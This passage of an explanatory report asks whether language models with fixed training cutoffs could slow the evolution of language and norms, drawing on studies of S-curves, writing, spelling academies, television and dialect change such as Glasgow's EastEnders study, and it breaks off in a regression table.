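# Could language models trained on past text slow the evolution of human language and norms?

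## What it would mean for a language model to slow language change

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and uses them to write new text. The text it learns from stops at some date, but the people who use the model go on coining words, dropping others and revising their ideas of what is polite or fair. Since the early 2020s, some linguists and AI researchers have asked whether heavy use of such models could keep a language, and the social norms people express in it, close to an earlier state.

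A clear case came from medicine in May 2026, when an international group renamed polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS) polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome (PMOS). According to Monash University's announcement, *Polyendocrine Metabolic Ovarian Syndrome*, more than 170 million women have the condition, and the old name had led people to think it was all about ovarian cysts. Endocrine News, in *Polyendocrine Metabolic Ovarian Syndrome*, reported a three-year transition, with the new name due to be fully adopted in the 2028 international guideline.

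Two of the leading AI models of that year learned from text that ends before the announcement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives January 2026 as the end of that model's training data, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives April 30, 2026, twelve days too early. A woman who describes her symptoms to either model will probably read "PCOS" in the answer, unless the model searches the web first. She may then use that name with her doctor and her sister. If enough people do the same, PMOS could take longer to catch on than it otherwise would. (It is a slightly flattering example. PMOS has dozens of patient and professional organizations and an awareness campaign behind it, and most new words have nobody.)

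### How a new form spreads

The mathematical model in *Utterance Selection Model of Language Change* treats language change as a competition between variants, which are "different ways of saying the same thing", such as "spilt" and "spilled" or "PCOS" and "PMOS". Speakers hear variants from other people, take up some of them and pass those on. *How individuals change language* (Blythe and Croft, 2021) describes change as emerging in a whole population from the interactions of individual speakers. The rate of change is how fast one variant replaces another in that population, or how fast new words come in and old ones go out.

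A successful variant usually spreads slowly at first, then rapidly, then slowly again, tracing an S-shaped curve. Nevalainen (2015), in *Descriptive adequacy of the S-curve model in diachronic studies of language change*, describes the sociolinguist William Labov's explanation for this shape. Early on, users of the old form rarely meet users of the new one, so few of them switch. Contact between the two groups peaks at the midpoint. Near the end, few conversations remain in which someone could still switch. In surviving English letters, "you" replaced "ye" as the subject of a sentence in less than a century, following such a curve.

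Ghanbarnejad, Gerlach and colleagues (2014), in *Extracting information from S-curves of language change*, put this into an equation borrowed from research on how products find buyers. If ρ is the share of people who have adopted the new form, then

dρ/dt = (a + bρ)(1 − ρ).

The factor 1 − ρ is the share of people still using the old form. The number b measures how readily those people copy others, so its effect grows as adopters become more common. The number a measures pressure from outside the population, such as a language academy or the mass media, and does not depend on how many have already switched. Ghanbarnejad and colleagues fitted the equation to yearly counts from Google's database of digitized books. The fit for the German spelling reform of 1996, which replaced "ß" with "ss" after short vowels, showed only outside pressure (a = 0.229, b = 0). The fit for the change from "Stroganoff"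 to "Stroganov" and similar spellings of Russian names showed only copying (a = 0, b = 0.099), and the fit for "spilled" showed almost only copying (a = 0.001, b = 0.030). With these values, the new form's share takes about ten years to rise from 10% to 90% for the German spellings, 44 for the Russian names and more than 130 for "spilled".

Real changes often depart from the curve. Feltgen, Fagard and Nadal (2017), in *Frequency patterns of semantic change*, followed 408 French expressions that acquired new meanings between 1321 and the present. They found at least one S-shaped rise in 295 of them. But in 69% of cases the new use stayed rare and steady for a long time, sometimes several centuries, before the rise, and most forms began to decline soon after their peak instead of settling at a plateau.

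### How a model comes to prefer one form

To build a language model, developers collect text up to a certain date, the knowledge cutoff, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next word of that text well. The model is then likely to produce the variants that dominate the text. In post-training, developers adjust the parameters again, often using human ratings, to shape how the model answers and which words it tends to use. After release, the parameters stay fixed until a new version replaces the old one. A model in this state is a frozen model, and its lag is the time between the usage it reflects and current usage.

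A model's lag behind current usage comes from its training text, but post-training can give it verbal habits that match neither past nor present usage. The best-known example is the frequent use of "delve" by early versions of ChatGPT. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, regard such a gap between a model's wording and its audience's norms as a form of misalignment, meaning a failure of the system to match what people want from it. Such a habit isn't a lag, and if people pick it up, their language changes.

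Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, argues that a language model should not count as one more speaker in the community. Han builds on the linguist Salikoko Mufwene's theory that each speaker assembles a personal version of the language from the utterances they happen to encounter. A human speaker encounters a small part of the community's language and influences a small part of the community. A model draws on text from a whole population, changes the proportions of the variants in it, and delivers the result to a great many people who have no other connection with one another. These people still choose which variants to use, but the model changes how often they encounter each one.

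### Trott's hypotheses

In July 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott worked through the possible outcomes in a post titled *Could language models change language?* He started with the predictive text in Gmail. Someone means to call a colleague's presentation "fascinating", sees the suggestion "interesting", finds it close enough and accepts it. One such email matters little, but Trott asked what would follow if this happened constantly, to everyone.

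Language models may not slow language change at all. Under Trott's null hypothesis, they make no noticeable difference to language, either because few people use them or because developers retrain them so often that they keep absorbing new usage. In the second case, models might lag a little behind the most inventive speakers, but not long enough to fix the language in place.

Under the hypothesis of slower change, one model serving many people keeps steering them toward the words that were most probable in its training text. How much the language slows would depend on where people use the model. If models wrote only office email, the language of office email would become more fixed while the rest of the language kept changing. Many languages have a similar split between a literary variety and everyday speech. In working notes of the same title from August 2021, Trott thought it fairly safe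 to expect this partial freeze.

Trott's other hypothesis is that language changes faster and in stranger ways. Unlike writing, a model can produce expressions that nobody has used before. A model tuned to one user might pick up that user's quirks and add some of its own. If such models also rewrote every incoming message to suit its reader, people would have to be intelligible only to the software, and the need to understand each other would no longer limit how odd their language became.

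Release dates mostly support the point about retraining. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, that model came out on September 1, 2026, less than three months after Fable 5, with a cutoff five months later. The new cutoff, June 2026, falls after the renaming of PCOS to PMOS. But the same page gives a cutoff of February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheapest of the current models, and Anthropic has promised to keep the original Fable 5 available until at least June 2027. A later cutoff also doesn't guarantee that a model will adopt the new name, because it adds only a few weeks of "PMOS" to decades of "PCOS", and the model learns from both.

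*Language models and language change*, a follow-up Trott wrote once chatbots were in wide use, contrasts two other possibilities. People could converge on the same expressions, or language could splinter into many personal styles, each tuned to a user or a model. Trott calls the second possibility the nova hypothesis, but thinks convergence is somewhat more likely because most people use one of a handful of models and rarely try to get unusual language out of them, and because post-training tends to narrow what a model writes. Trott relays an extreme case from OpenAI's early days, when researchers pushed a model too hard toward positive sentiment and it steered whatever text they gave it toward a wedding party.

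Trott admits in a footnote to having overlooked another possibility, that people would start avoiding whatever sounds like a machine. Mezeklieva (2026) takes up that idea in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. If people did react this way, models would cause language to change by leading people to avoid the words models use.

### Slowing, homogenization and redirection

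Trott's hypothesis of slower change includes a second claim, that models would end up "homogenizing language to some degree". The follow-up links the two even more closely. But slower change and homogenization are separate claims, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for the other.

Language models slow a change if it still happens but takes longer. For example, a new word might spread from 10% of speakers to 90% in 22 years without models, but take 44 years with them. In the equation above, with a at zero, halving b from 0.2 to 0.1 has this effect.

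Homogenization is a fall in the variety of forms or views across people at one time. One simple measure is the chance that two people picked at random use different words for the same thing. Suppose four words share a meaning and each is used by a quarter of speakers, so the chance is 75%. Then models favor a new fifth word, and within five years 80% of speakers use it, while the older four keep 5% each. The chance has dropped to 35%. The population has become much more uniform by changing very fast, with four in five people dropping the word they used to use.

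Models can also slow a change and, for a time, keep variety higher than it would otherwise be. In the slowing example, after 22 years the community without models is split 90% to 10%, so two random speakers differ 18% of the time. The community with models is only halfway through the change, split 50% to 50%, so two random speakers differ half the time.

Redirection means that language models alter which change occurs. Suppose 80% of speakers use an old word and 10% use each of two new ones. Without models, the first new word would reach 60% in ten years while the second stayed at 10%. With models, the second would reach 60% while the first stayed at 10%. The old word falls to 30% either way, so the models have changed which new word spreads, but not the pace of change or the variety of words in use.

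Distinguishing these effects changes how we classify published claims. Sourati (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, warns of convergence as everyone comes to rely on the same models. This claim concerns variety and doesn't address the pace of change. Fitterer (2025), in *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, found that online news in 2024 contained more of the words typical of language models, while two measures of vocabulary diversity barely moved and another rose. That looks like redirection without homogenization, although such measures capture how varied a text's vocabulary is and could miss a tendency of different writers to sound alike. Han makes the same distinction, saying that a word models favor can spread widely while people's overall usage stays as varied as before.

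### What slowing would require

Trott argues in a follow-up that models can influence language only if many people use them, their output differs from what people would have written anyway, and users absorb some of that output. Slowing language change is a more specific effect, so it requires more specific conditions.

To slow a change in language, a model has to be widely used in the kinds of speech and writing where the change is under way. A model that parents use mostly to draft reports can't slow changes in the slang that teenagers invent in conversation. The model's output also has to lag behind current usage. Overusing "delve", for example, makes its output distinctive but not out of date. Finally, the lag has to last. Once a new version of the model prefers "PMOS", it pushes people who still use "PCOS" towards the newer term, so the same technology could delay the early part of a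 change and speed up the end.

People also have to copy what they read. There is good evidence that people reuse words and constructions they have recently encountered. Trott cites some evidence that the effect can last up to a week for sentence structure, which may be long enough if people use the model every day. But Han expects only some forms to spread quietly, while others spread quickly and then fall out of use once people recognize them as "AI-like", and others never catch on.

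The least discussed condition is that copying from models must outweigh copying from other people. Suppose someone meets a term a hundred times a year in other people's speech and writing, sixty times in its new form and forty in the old. A model that adds five uses of the old form lowers the new form's share from 60% to 57%, which hardly matters. If it adds twenty, the share drops to 50%. Much then depends on whether a model's use of a word influences people as much as a friend's does. The same conditions apply to norms and values, which critics of language models were already warning about in 2021.

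Even if all of this held, the slowing would be hard to detect directly, because that requires estimating how fast the language would have changed without the models. Past rates are a poor guide. Nevalainen describes some changes that took a few decades, others that took many centuries, and some that reversed. The use of "do" in plain statements ("they do go") spread through the 16th century but began to decline early in the 17th, possibly because James I brought a court from Scotland, where the construction was uncommon. If a new word stopped spreading in 2027, it would be hard to tell whether chatbots had held it back or whether it would have stopped anyway.

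To test whether a model influences usage, Han proposes treating the release of a new version as a sudden shock. If the new version drops a word and its heaviest users drop it some months later, while other people keep using it, the model probably contributed. That would establish influence, but showing that the model slowed change would also require an estimate of how usage would have changed without it. Trott notes that the lack of such an estimate also hampers a much older dispute over whether writing slows language change. Settling that dispute would require knowing how fast languages without writing change, and those languages have left few records.

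## Writing, print and official standards

Writing is the closest precedent for a frozen model. A book keeps the language its author used, and people may still read it centuries later. Many people believe that writing, and later print, slowed language change for this reason. Testing this belief requires measuring how fast languages change, which linguists have found surprisingly hard.

### Measuring the pace of change

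In the early 1950s the linguist Morris Swadesh proposed measuring language change with a short list of basic meanings, such as body parts, family relations and simple actions. Nearly every language has words for these, and speakers seldom replace them. Swadesh assumed that each word had a small, constant chance of being replaced, like a radioactive atom's chance of decaying. Linguists could then estimate how long ago two related languages split by counting the differences between their lists.

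Nettle (1999), in *Is the rate of linguistic change constant?*, recounts that early comparisons suggested a fairly constant rate of change, but later ones found that it varied a good deal. An extreme case is Muyuw, a language with about three thousand speakers on an island off New Guinea. Its speakers replaced 13% of their words in 50 years, which should have taken 685 years by Swadesh's clock.

Linguists kept using the word list after the clock fell out of use, because it can also show which words change faster than others. Pagel, Atkinson and Meade (2007), in *Frequency of word-use predicts rates of lexical evolution throughout Indo-European history*, used it this way for the Indo-European family, which includes English, Greek and Hindi. They counted how many distinct words these languages have for each meaning, and estimated how fast speakers must have replaced words to produce that variety.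 They found that speakers replaced common words more slowly than rare ones. Monaghan and Roberts, in *Cognitive influences in language evolution*, report the usual explanation that changing a very common word causes more misunderstandings. In 2018 Pagel and Meade confirmed part of this pattern outside Indo-European, finding that speakers of Bantu and Austronesian languages also replace the words for one to five exceptionally slowly.

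Grammar follows a similar pattern. Discover's *Evolution of language* cites a study of 177 verbs that were irregular in Old English, 98 of which are still irregular. A verb 100 times rarer than another became regular ten times as fast.

The evidence is weaker when researchers follow single languages through time. *The role of frequency of use in lexical change* compares 1,147 Latin words with their Spanish counterparts and 1,231 Classical Greek words with their Modern Greek ones. It rates change on a six-point scale, from regular shifts in sound to replacement by a foreign word. Common words had changed slightly less in both languages, but this pattern came from rare words that speakers had replaced with foreign ones. Monaghan and Roberts found that among common English and Dutch words, the more frequent ones are less likely to be borrowings, while among rare words, the more frequent ones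 are more likely to be. They suggest that people have to use a word at least occasionally before another can replace it.

Parts of a language change at different speeds, so a list of words chosen for their stability will miss most of what matters for this report. A language could keep its words for "hand" and "two" for a thousand years while replacing its medical vocabulary every generation.

### Why a written language might change slowly anyway

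Even if a written language changes more slowly than an unwritten one, writing might not be the cause. According to Nettle, the pace of change depends on how people pass a language on, which depends on how they raise children, how much they move around, how many of them speak a second language, and whether custom forbids certain words.

Nettle used a computer simulation to test how the number of speakers affects language change. Simulated people live on a grid and learn one of two variants while they are young. Each learner weighs how many people use a variant, how close those people are and how much status they have, and one learner in twenty adopts the opposite variant by mistake. Usually more than 90% of the population share a variant. Now and then the rarer one becomes common around a few influential people, reaches a critical number of users and takes over. These takeovers were much more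 frequent in communities of fewer than 200 to 250 people, but size made no further difference above that.

Written languages tend to have many speakers, so a simple comparison with unwritten ones could mistake the effect of size for the effect of writing. There are also few of them. *Sprachwandel und Schriftlichkeit*, a German handbook chapter on language change and writing, cites a count of about 660 written languages, past and present, and estimates that 10 to 15% of all languages have an established culture of writing. (Nettle's simulation covers only one linguistic item and levels off at a few hundred speakers, so it can't explain why a language with ten million speakers would change more slowly than one with ten thousand.)

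Norwegian changed more slowly after print arrived in Europe, though the timing alone does not show that print was the cause. In *Quantifying linguistic changes*, Sandøy put a passage from a medieval saga into the Norwegian of about 1200, 1500 and 2000, and counted the changes in sound and grammar from each version to the next. There were 20 changes in the first 300 years and 11 in the next 500, a fall from nearly seven a century to about two. The slower period begins within decades of Gutenberg's first printing.

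Sandøy doesn't attribute the fall to print and leaves its cause open. The same paper gives a reason to look for causes other than print, because it found large differences between communities in the 20th century, when Norwegians had long had schools and newspapers. In Vinje, a stable rural parish, young speakers used a new grammatical ending or form about 9 times in every 1,000 words. In Tyssedal, a new industrial town that drew people from the whole country, the rate was about 39. In Odda, the industrial town next door, it was only 5, perhaps because Odda already had a strong local identity before the factories came. Widespread literacy therefore didn't prevent a sevenfold difference between neighboring towns.

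### Old texts and old forms

A better argument for a slowing effect relies on prestige. *Did the written word slow the evolution of language?* (2016), a post on a linguistics blog, argues that writing slows change by helping to make conservative versions of a language, modeled on old records, the most prestigious ones. Schools then teach those versions, and people imitate them when they want to sound formal. According to the post, putting words on paper is not enough without this prestige. It argues that British and American English have been apart long enough to be separate languages, but that their written norms have kept them similar.

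Icelandic is the usual example in arguments that writing slows language change. *Did the written word slow the evolution of language?* repeats the widely held view that Icelandic has changed relatively little because Icelanders could all read and knew the sagas, their medieval prose narratives. But Iceland was also isolated. An article in the journal *Íslenzk tunga* (1961) points out that hardly anyone immigrated after the original settlement, and that the once frequent traffic with Norway dwindled from the 14th century on. If newcomers speed change, as they seem to have done in Tyssedal, Icelandic would have changed slowly even without written sagas. The Icelandic case alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

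Icelandic also changed. *Icelandic Dialectology* (1961) describes how its old long vowels turned into diphthongs, much as they did in western Norway. Icelanders who could read the sagas were pronouncing them differently from the people who wrote them. The modern language also resembles the medieval one partly because 19th-century purists removed most of the Danish loanwords. By the definition of rate used here, that campaign sped up change, even though it moved the language back toward an older form.

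The vowels suggest a more general objection, that writing may stabilize only the written language. *Sprachwandel und Schriftlichkeit* describes speech and writing as two inventories that literate adults keep side by side, and singles out French as a language in which the two differ markedly. A French writer distinguishes *parle*, *parles* and *parlent* (three forms of "speak"), but a speaker normally pronounces all three the same way. Someone who used spelling to judge how fast French has changed would miss the loss of those endings in speech. This complicates historical research, since nearly all evidence from before sound recording is written.

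The same chapter argues that writing can also contribute to change. Writers can't point at things or assume the reader is present, so they need constructions that speakers can do without. Speakers can then adopt these constructions too. Longreads' *Will Podcasts and Video Journalism Make Our Syntax Less Rich* (2017) gives the example of phrases like "the dog that was hit by the car", which are very rare in speech and more common in text. Children who encounter many complex sentences understand them more easily and use them more readily when they talk.

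Writing also changes when people find new uses for it. In *The internet makes writing as innovative as speech*, Cameron (2017) argues that a medium with new functions needs new forms. Cameron regards emojis and abbreviations such as "smh" ("shaking my head") as signs of a deeper change in how people relate to writing. On this view, older writing was conservative partly because of what people used it for.

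### Testing the effect of writing on syntax

The most direct test concerns syntax, the way words and clauses combine into sentences. A popular view is that writing made sentences more hierarchical, with clauses inside other clauses. Nautilus' *The Rise and Fall of the English Sentence* contrasts a Hittite text that strings its clauses together with "and" with Akkadian sentences as intricate as those of Henry James. If that view is right, writing altered the direction of change but did not necessarily slow it. One study makes it possible to test for both effects.

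In *Writing does not impact the evolutionary dynamics of syntax*, Meloni, Cathcart and colleagues (2025) first compared present-day speech and writing. They took 31,277 sentences from speech, 35,103 from fiction and 33,454 from Wikipedia, using collections in 30 languages with each word's grammatical role marked. For each sentence they counted the clauses and measured how deeply they were nested. "You drive, you look ahead" has two clauses side by side, while "When driving, you look ahead" puts one inside the other. After allowing for family relationships between languages, geography and differences between the collections, they found no significant difference between speech and writing on either measure.

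This first result is weak evidence about the history of writing, because many of the speakers could presumably read. If reading had already changed how they talked, their speech and their writing would look alike.

The second analysis deals with history. Meloni and colleagues examined 763 ways of combining clauses in 59 languages from three families, and recorded whether each was asymmetric, for instance because one clause allows fewer word orders or verb endings than the other. They then reconstructed how this asymmetry evolved along the family trees, using an equation that describes a quantity which wanders at random while something pulls it toward a typical value:

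dX = α(θ − X)dt + σdW.

Here X is a language's tendency toward asymmetric constructions, and dW is random noise. The typical value of X is θ, the strength of the pull toward it is α, and σ sets the size of the random changes. Meloni and colleagues let all three parameters differ between branches of the tree with writing and branches without it. If writing made syntax more hierarchical, θ should differ between the two groups. If writing slowed random change, σ should be smaller on the branches with writing.

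They found no significant difference in any of the three. The best estimate of σ was lower with writing in every family, but each 95% interval extended well past zero. In Indo-European, for example, the difference was −0.25, with an interval from −1.62 to 0.47. The closest result to a significant difference was a stronger pull in Indo-European, with an estimated 95% probability that α was higher with writing.

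The long-run variance of X is σ²/(2α), so a smaller σ or a larger α keeps languages closer to the typical value. The abstract *Writing does not Impact the Evolution of Syntax* reports weak evidence of lower variance in one language family and suggests that writing may have made norms stricter. The slowing hypothesis predicts lower variance, but this evidence is far too weak to establish the hypothesis. The intervals are also too wide to rule out slowing, and the analysis doesn't cover vocabulary or pronunciation.

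Walkden (2025), in *Parataxis and hypotaxis in historical corpora*, also found little evidence that syntax moves steadily toward greater hierarchy. In grammatically annotated texts from seven languages, the share of subordinate clauses depended on a text's genre, not its date. Chinese may be an exception. Zhang (2023), in *Has Chinese always been an analytic language?*, notes that Old Chinese had various ways of altering the form of a word, contrary to a common assumption, and considers writing as a possible influence on how the grammar evolved.

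Syntax also kept changing under fixed written standards. *Syntactic language change in English and German* examines political speech from 1860 to 2020, a formal register in two highly standardized languages. In both languages, long sentences became more deeply layered in their grammatical structure, while short sentences became flatter. The exact trends depend heavily on which software analyzes the sentences.

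### What academies and dictionaries do

Standardization means selecting and promoting one variety of a language as the correct one, through schools, dictionaries, print or law. In *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*, Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018) found that standardization can also speed up language change, though people usually think of it as slowing change. They tracked 2,541 spellings, words and verb forms in English and Spanish books published between 1800 and 2008, and sorted them by who, if anyone, had promoted the new form.

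The Royal Spanish Academy, the official body that oversees the language, ordered 23 of the changes, including the switch from *quando* ("when") to *cuando* in 1815. Books dropped the old spellings abruptly after these reforms. Switching spellings took about as long in 1815, for which the data contain 59 books, as in 1954, for which they contain 2,774.

Another 900 changes replaced British spellings with American ones, such as "center" for "centre". Noah Webster's dictionaries, and later the *Chicago Tribune* and President Theodore Roosevelt, supported these changes, but no academy did. The new spellings spread more slowly and much less evenly. For example, "behavior" overtook "behaviour" almost a century before "behaviors" overtook "behaviours".

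No official body drove the remaining changes. Spanish has two interchangeable endings for the past subjunctive, *-ra* and *-se*, and over two centuries the share of *-ra* rose from about 20% to about 80%. In American books, American words such as "garbage" gradually replaced British ones such as "rubbish". The accented spelling *sólo* ("only") gained on *solo* for decades before the Academy followed usage and put it in its dictionary in 1956.

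Amato and colleagues explain all these patterns with one model. Each year, authors add new uses of the old or the new form to the stock of books. A fraction c of authors are committed sources, meaning that they influence others and never change their own choice. Of the rest, a fraction γ (gamma) follow the institution, and everyone else copies the forms in proportion to how common they already are. If n(t) is the new form's share in year t, then

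n(t + 1) = (1 − c)(1 − γ)n(t) + (1 − c)γE + c.

E is 1 if the institution backs the new form, 0 if it backs the old one and ½ if it is neutral. The final c applies only when the committed authors use the new form. In the table, they use the old form in the first two rows and the new form in the other three. The last column follows from the fitted values of c and γ.

| Change | γ | c | Years to cover half the remaining distance |
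|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Spanish spellings, ordered by the Academy | 0.2 | 0.006 | 3 |
| 900 American spellings, promoted by dictionaries | 0.02 | 0.003 | 30 |
| *sólo* for *solo* | 0.003 | 0.02 | 30 |
| *-ra* for *-se* in 1,571 Spanish verbs | almost 0 | 0.005 | 140 |
| 46 American words and expressions | almost 0 | 0.002 | 350 |

By this measure, the Academy had ten times the influence of American dictionaries, and its reforms took hold at about the same pace in common words as in rare ones. The *sólo* row shows that a small group of authors who always use the same form can also change usage fairly quickly, about as fast as the dictionaries did.

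The 1815 reform is also a clear measured case of advice about how people ought to write changing what they do write, since it has an exact date and usage changed sharply right after it. Still, comparing the Academy's changes with the unsponsored ones isn't quite fair, because the Academy's successes are all spellings, which a copy editor can correct without the author noticing, while most of the unsponsored changes involve grammar or word choice. Amato and colleagues also studied only changes that did take place, so their data can't show how often an institution fails or how often it stops a new form from spreading.

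The model can suggest what stopping one would look like, though. Take *-ra*, with about 20% of uses in 1800 and a committed minority of 0.005, and suppose that an institution had backed the old ending *-se*, so that E is 0. The new form then stops growing when its share reaches

n = c / (c + γ − cγ).

With an institution as strong as the American dictionaries (γ = 0.02) backing the old form, the ending *-ra* would have stayed at 20%, its level in 1800. With one as strong as the Academy, it would have fallen to about 2.5%. With none, it would have kept rising toward 100%, as it seems to be doing. An institution therefore speeds or blocks a change depending on which form it backs, and even modest pressure for the old form can stop a slow change completely.

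### A store of text that also writes

Old spellings can remain in books long after a reform, but they return to general use only if people choose to write them. More than a century after the reform replaced *quando* with *cuando*, the old spelling still appeared in works such as a 1954 collection of documents on a revolution of 1809 and a 1977 catalog of liturgical manuscripts. Readers are not led to copy it, because they can see from the cover that these books are about old texts.

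A language model removes that step, because it can put an older form into a new email or report with no sign that the form is old. A frozen model also behaves much like one of the committed authors in the equation, because it keeps producing the same mix of forms however much other people's usage changes. Unlike a committed author, who always uses one form, a model may use "PCOS" in most answers and "PMOS" in some.

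How much this matters depends partly on γ, the share of people who adopt the model's usage, and the argument from prestige applies here. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct a job application is using it as a dictionary and will probably accept its choice of word. Someone who asks it for a recipe has no particular reason to copy its style. American dictionaries changed spelling with a γ of only 0.02, so a model could have an effect even if people didn't follow it very often.

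Academies choose which form to back, and in the cases above they backed the new one. When a form has changed recently, a model will nearly always use the old one unless its developers intervene, which is a reason to expect models to slow change more than academies do. But once a new version of a widely used model mostly uses "PMOS", its output could change suddenly and the people who rely on it could quickly follow, much as in a spelling reform.

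The history of writing also fits Trott's expectation that any freeze would be partial. Written French kept endings that speakers no longer pronounce, and Icelandic vowels changed while people still read the sagas. But models can influence more kinds of language than books did. People also use them to draft casual messages, a kind of writing that Cameron found as innovative as speech, and many models now produce speech.

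## Radio, television and dialects

Books spread the standard language, but readers kept pronouncing it in their own way. Radio and television spread the standard pronunciation too. Stuart-Smith's *The view from the couch* describes the resulting prediction that dialect speakers would gradually adopt the national standard and their dialects would disappear, because millions of them now heard the standard at home every day and everyone supposedly admired it.

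That prediction is about homogenization, not slower change. Broadcasting would slow change only if it kept people using their existing forms while newer ones spread around them.

### Words but not accents

For most of the television age, sociolinguists (linguists who study how language varies between groups of people) in Britain and North America thought that broadcasting did neither of these things, though they accepted that it spread words and made people more aware of other accents. In *Talk the Talk?*, the linguist Jack Chambers gives the example of Luc, a seven-year-old who tells his father, "you got punk'd!" The word came from *Punk'd*, an MTV series of practical jokes that was on too late for Luc to watch, so he had picked it up from family and friends. Most such words fade within a few years. Chambers sees "zero evidence" that broadcasting has spread changes in sounds or grammar.

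Chambers looks at cases where any such effect should be obvious. William Labov found that African American speech in inner-city Philadelphia was drifting away from other dialects, although its speakers heard standard American English for up to eight hours a day on television and at school. A hearing boy named Vincent, whose deaf parents used sign language with him, watched television regularly but still couldn't speak at three. Uptalk, the habit of ending a statement with the rising tone of a question, spread to nearly every English-speaking country in a few decades, although newsreaders and sitcom characters didn't use it.

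Vincent's case is weak evidence about language change, because learning to talk at all is much harder than picking up a new vowel. Uptalk is more relevant. Television kept broadcasting the older intonation to whole countries, much as a frozen model keeps producing an older word. Uptalk spread anyway, though it might have spread faster without television.

The usual explanation is that people pick up new sounds in conversation, by adjusting to one another without noticing. Viewers have no such exchange with a newsreader. The sociolinguist Peter Trudgill wrote in a 2014 debate that "one does not interact verbally with the TV". Sayers quotes this in *Model answers* and replies that viewers can become so involved with the people on screen that watching has some of the effects of talking to them. Media researchers call this parasocial interaction. Trudgill had once allowed television a small part,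 according to Sayers (2014) in *The mediated innovation model*. In 1986 he suggested that London programs might "soften up" viewers elsewhere by making them like London speech, though without causing them to adopt it.

### Accents that diverged, then faded

Labov's main evidence against the power of broadcasting was that large American cities were sounding less and less alike. In NPR's *American Accent Undergoing Great Vowel Shift*, Labov says the short vowels of "pit", "pet" and "pat" had stayed the same for a thousand years. Around 1950, just as Americans were buying their first televisions, these vowels began to change in Chicago, Detroit, Buffalo and other cities near the Great Lakes, an area of about 34 million people. Labov's team took the word "block" from a recording of someone saying "living on one block" and played it to listeners in Chicago, Atlanta and Birmingham. Almost all of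 them wrote down "black".

Smaller dialects were disappearing at the same time. Labov expected a city of a couple of hundred thousand people to give up its own dialect for that of the surrounding region, not for standard English. Linguists call this loss of local differences dialect leveling. Dialects within a region can therefore become more alike even as the regions themselves grow more different.

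Labov's picture is now partly out of date. Renwick, Stanley and colleagues (2023), in *Boomer Peak or Gen X Cliff?*, describe a decline since the late 20th century in both the Great Lakes vowels and the traditional Southern ones. They measured the Southern vowels in recordings of 135 White Georgians from seven generations, the oldest born in the 1880s. In a strong Southern accent, "prize" sounds something like "prahz", and the vowels of "bait" and "bet" nearly trade places. These features lasted through the baby boomers, then declined sharply, starting with people born after 1965. The pattern was much the same among college graduates alone, so it isn't due only to the younger speakers all having been to college.

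The leading explanation is migration. Few people moved to Georgia before the Second World War, but by the 1980s it was one of the most popular destinations for Americans moving between states, and children there grew up with classmates from many different places. Renwick and colleagues think the stigma attached to Southern speech probably contributed too, although they warn that their recordings are too varied to establish causes. An Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado reports that linguists don't believe the mass media played a significant role. The Independent's version of the story describes a woman who grew up in Atlanta in the 1940s and 50s with an accent that her New York relatives charged their friends a quarter to hear. Her two sons also grew up in Atlanta, but they don't have the accent.

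The timing is also evidence against television as the cause. Baby boomers were the first Americans to grow up with it, and in Georgia they kept the Southern vowels. Flurry's *Mobility and education are reshaping Black accents in Georgia* describes a later study by the same research team, which found that Black Georgians' vowels stayed fairly stable until Generation Z, born since the late 1990s. Both groups had television for decades, but their accents changed at different times. The study links the later change to migration and education.

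In Georgia, then, speech changed very fast as it became less distinctive. The accent people are losing wasn't especially old, either. According to The Conversation's *Do accents disappear?*, pronouncing "pen" like "pin" spread through most of the South only in the first half of the 20th century.

It is unclear whether American accents as a whole are converging. Language Log's *Are local accents doomed?* (January 2026) contrasts reports of fading Southern speech with Labov's 2012 conclusion that big-city dialects differed more from one another than they had a century earlier. People can also keep accents distinct on purpose, or at least through their sense of who they are. Ohio State University's *For some Americans, their accent isn’t just related to where they live* (2026) describes a small study of rural Ohio in which men who identified as "country" and liked hunting and pickup trucks had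 different vowels from neighbors who preferred theater and golf.

### EastEnders in Glasgow

The best evidence that television can affect pronunciation comes from Glasgow. In the late 1990s, researchers noticed that working-class teenagers in the city were using two sounds associated with Cockney, the traditional working-class accent of London. They said "fink" for "think" (TH-fronting) and replaced the "l" in words like "milk" with a vowel like the one in "good" (L-vocalization). These teenagers seldom met anyone from London. Middle-class Glaswegians, who had more contact with people from England, kept the Scottish sounds. Journalists quickly suggested that the cause was *EastEnders*, a soap opera set in London that drew about 18 million viewers a week, nearly a third of the British population.

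*Television can also be a factor in language change* (Stuart-Smith, Pryce and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea in an inner-city district of Glasgow. 36 adolescents, aged 11 to 16, and 12 adults read a list of words aloud and chatted with a friend. Questionnaires and interviews covered their contacts inside and outside the city, attitudes to accents, social life, music, films, computers, sport and television. The researchers also analyzed the actors' pronunciation in London dramas that the adolescents watched.

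Stuart-Smith (2007) reports in *Some data on television as a factor in accent change* that groups of adolescents used "f" for "th" in 46% to 66% of cases when reading the list and 22% to 55% in conversation, while the adults almost never did. The adolescents also replaced "l" with a vowel in about three-quarters of cases on the list, compared with about a third for the adults, but the two generations were much closer on this sound in conversation.

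The team used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each variable while holding the others constant, to see which adolescents had adopted the London sound most. Each number in the table is the factor by which a condition multiplied the odds of the London sound in the 2007 analysis.

| Sound and task | Position in the word | Local social life | Contact with relatives in England | Engagement with *EastEnders* |
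|---|---|---|---|---|
| "th", word list | 1.9 | 1.6 (disliking school) | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| "th", conversation | 11.7 | 1.2 (going out on weekend nights) | no clear link | 1.4 |
| "l", word list | 2.8 | 4.6 (breaking uniform rules) | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| "l", conversation | 6.7 | no clear link | no clear link | 2.0 |

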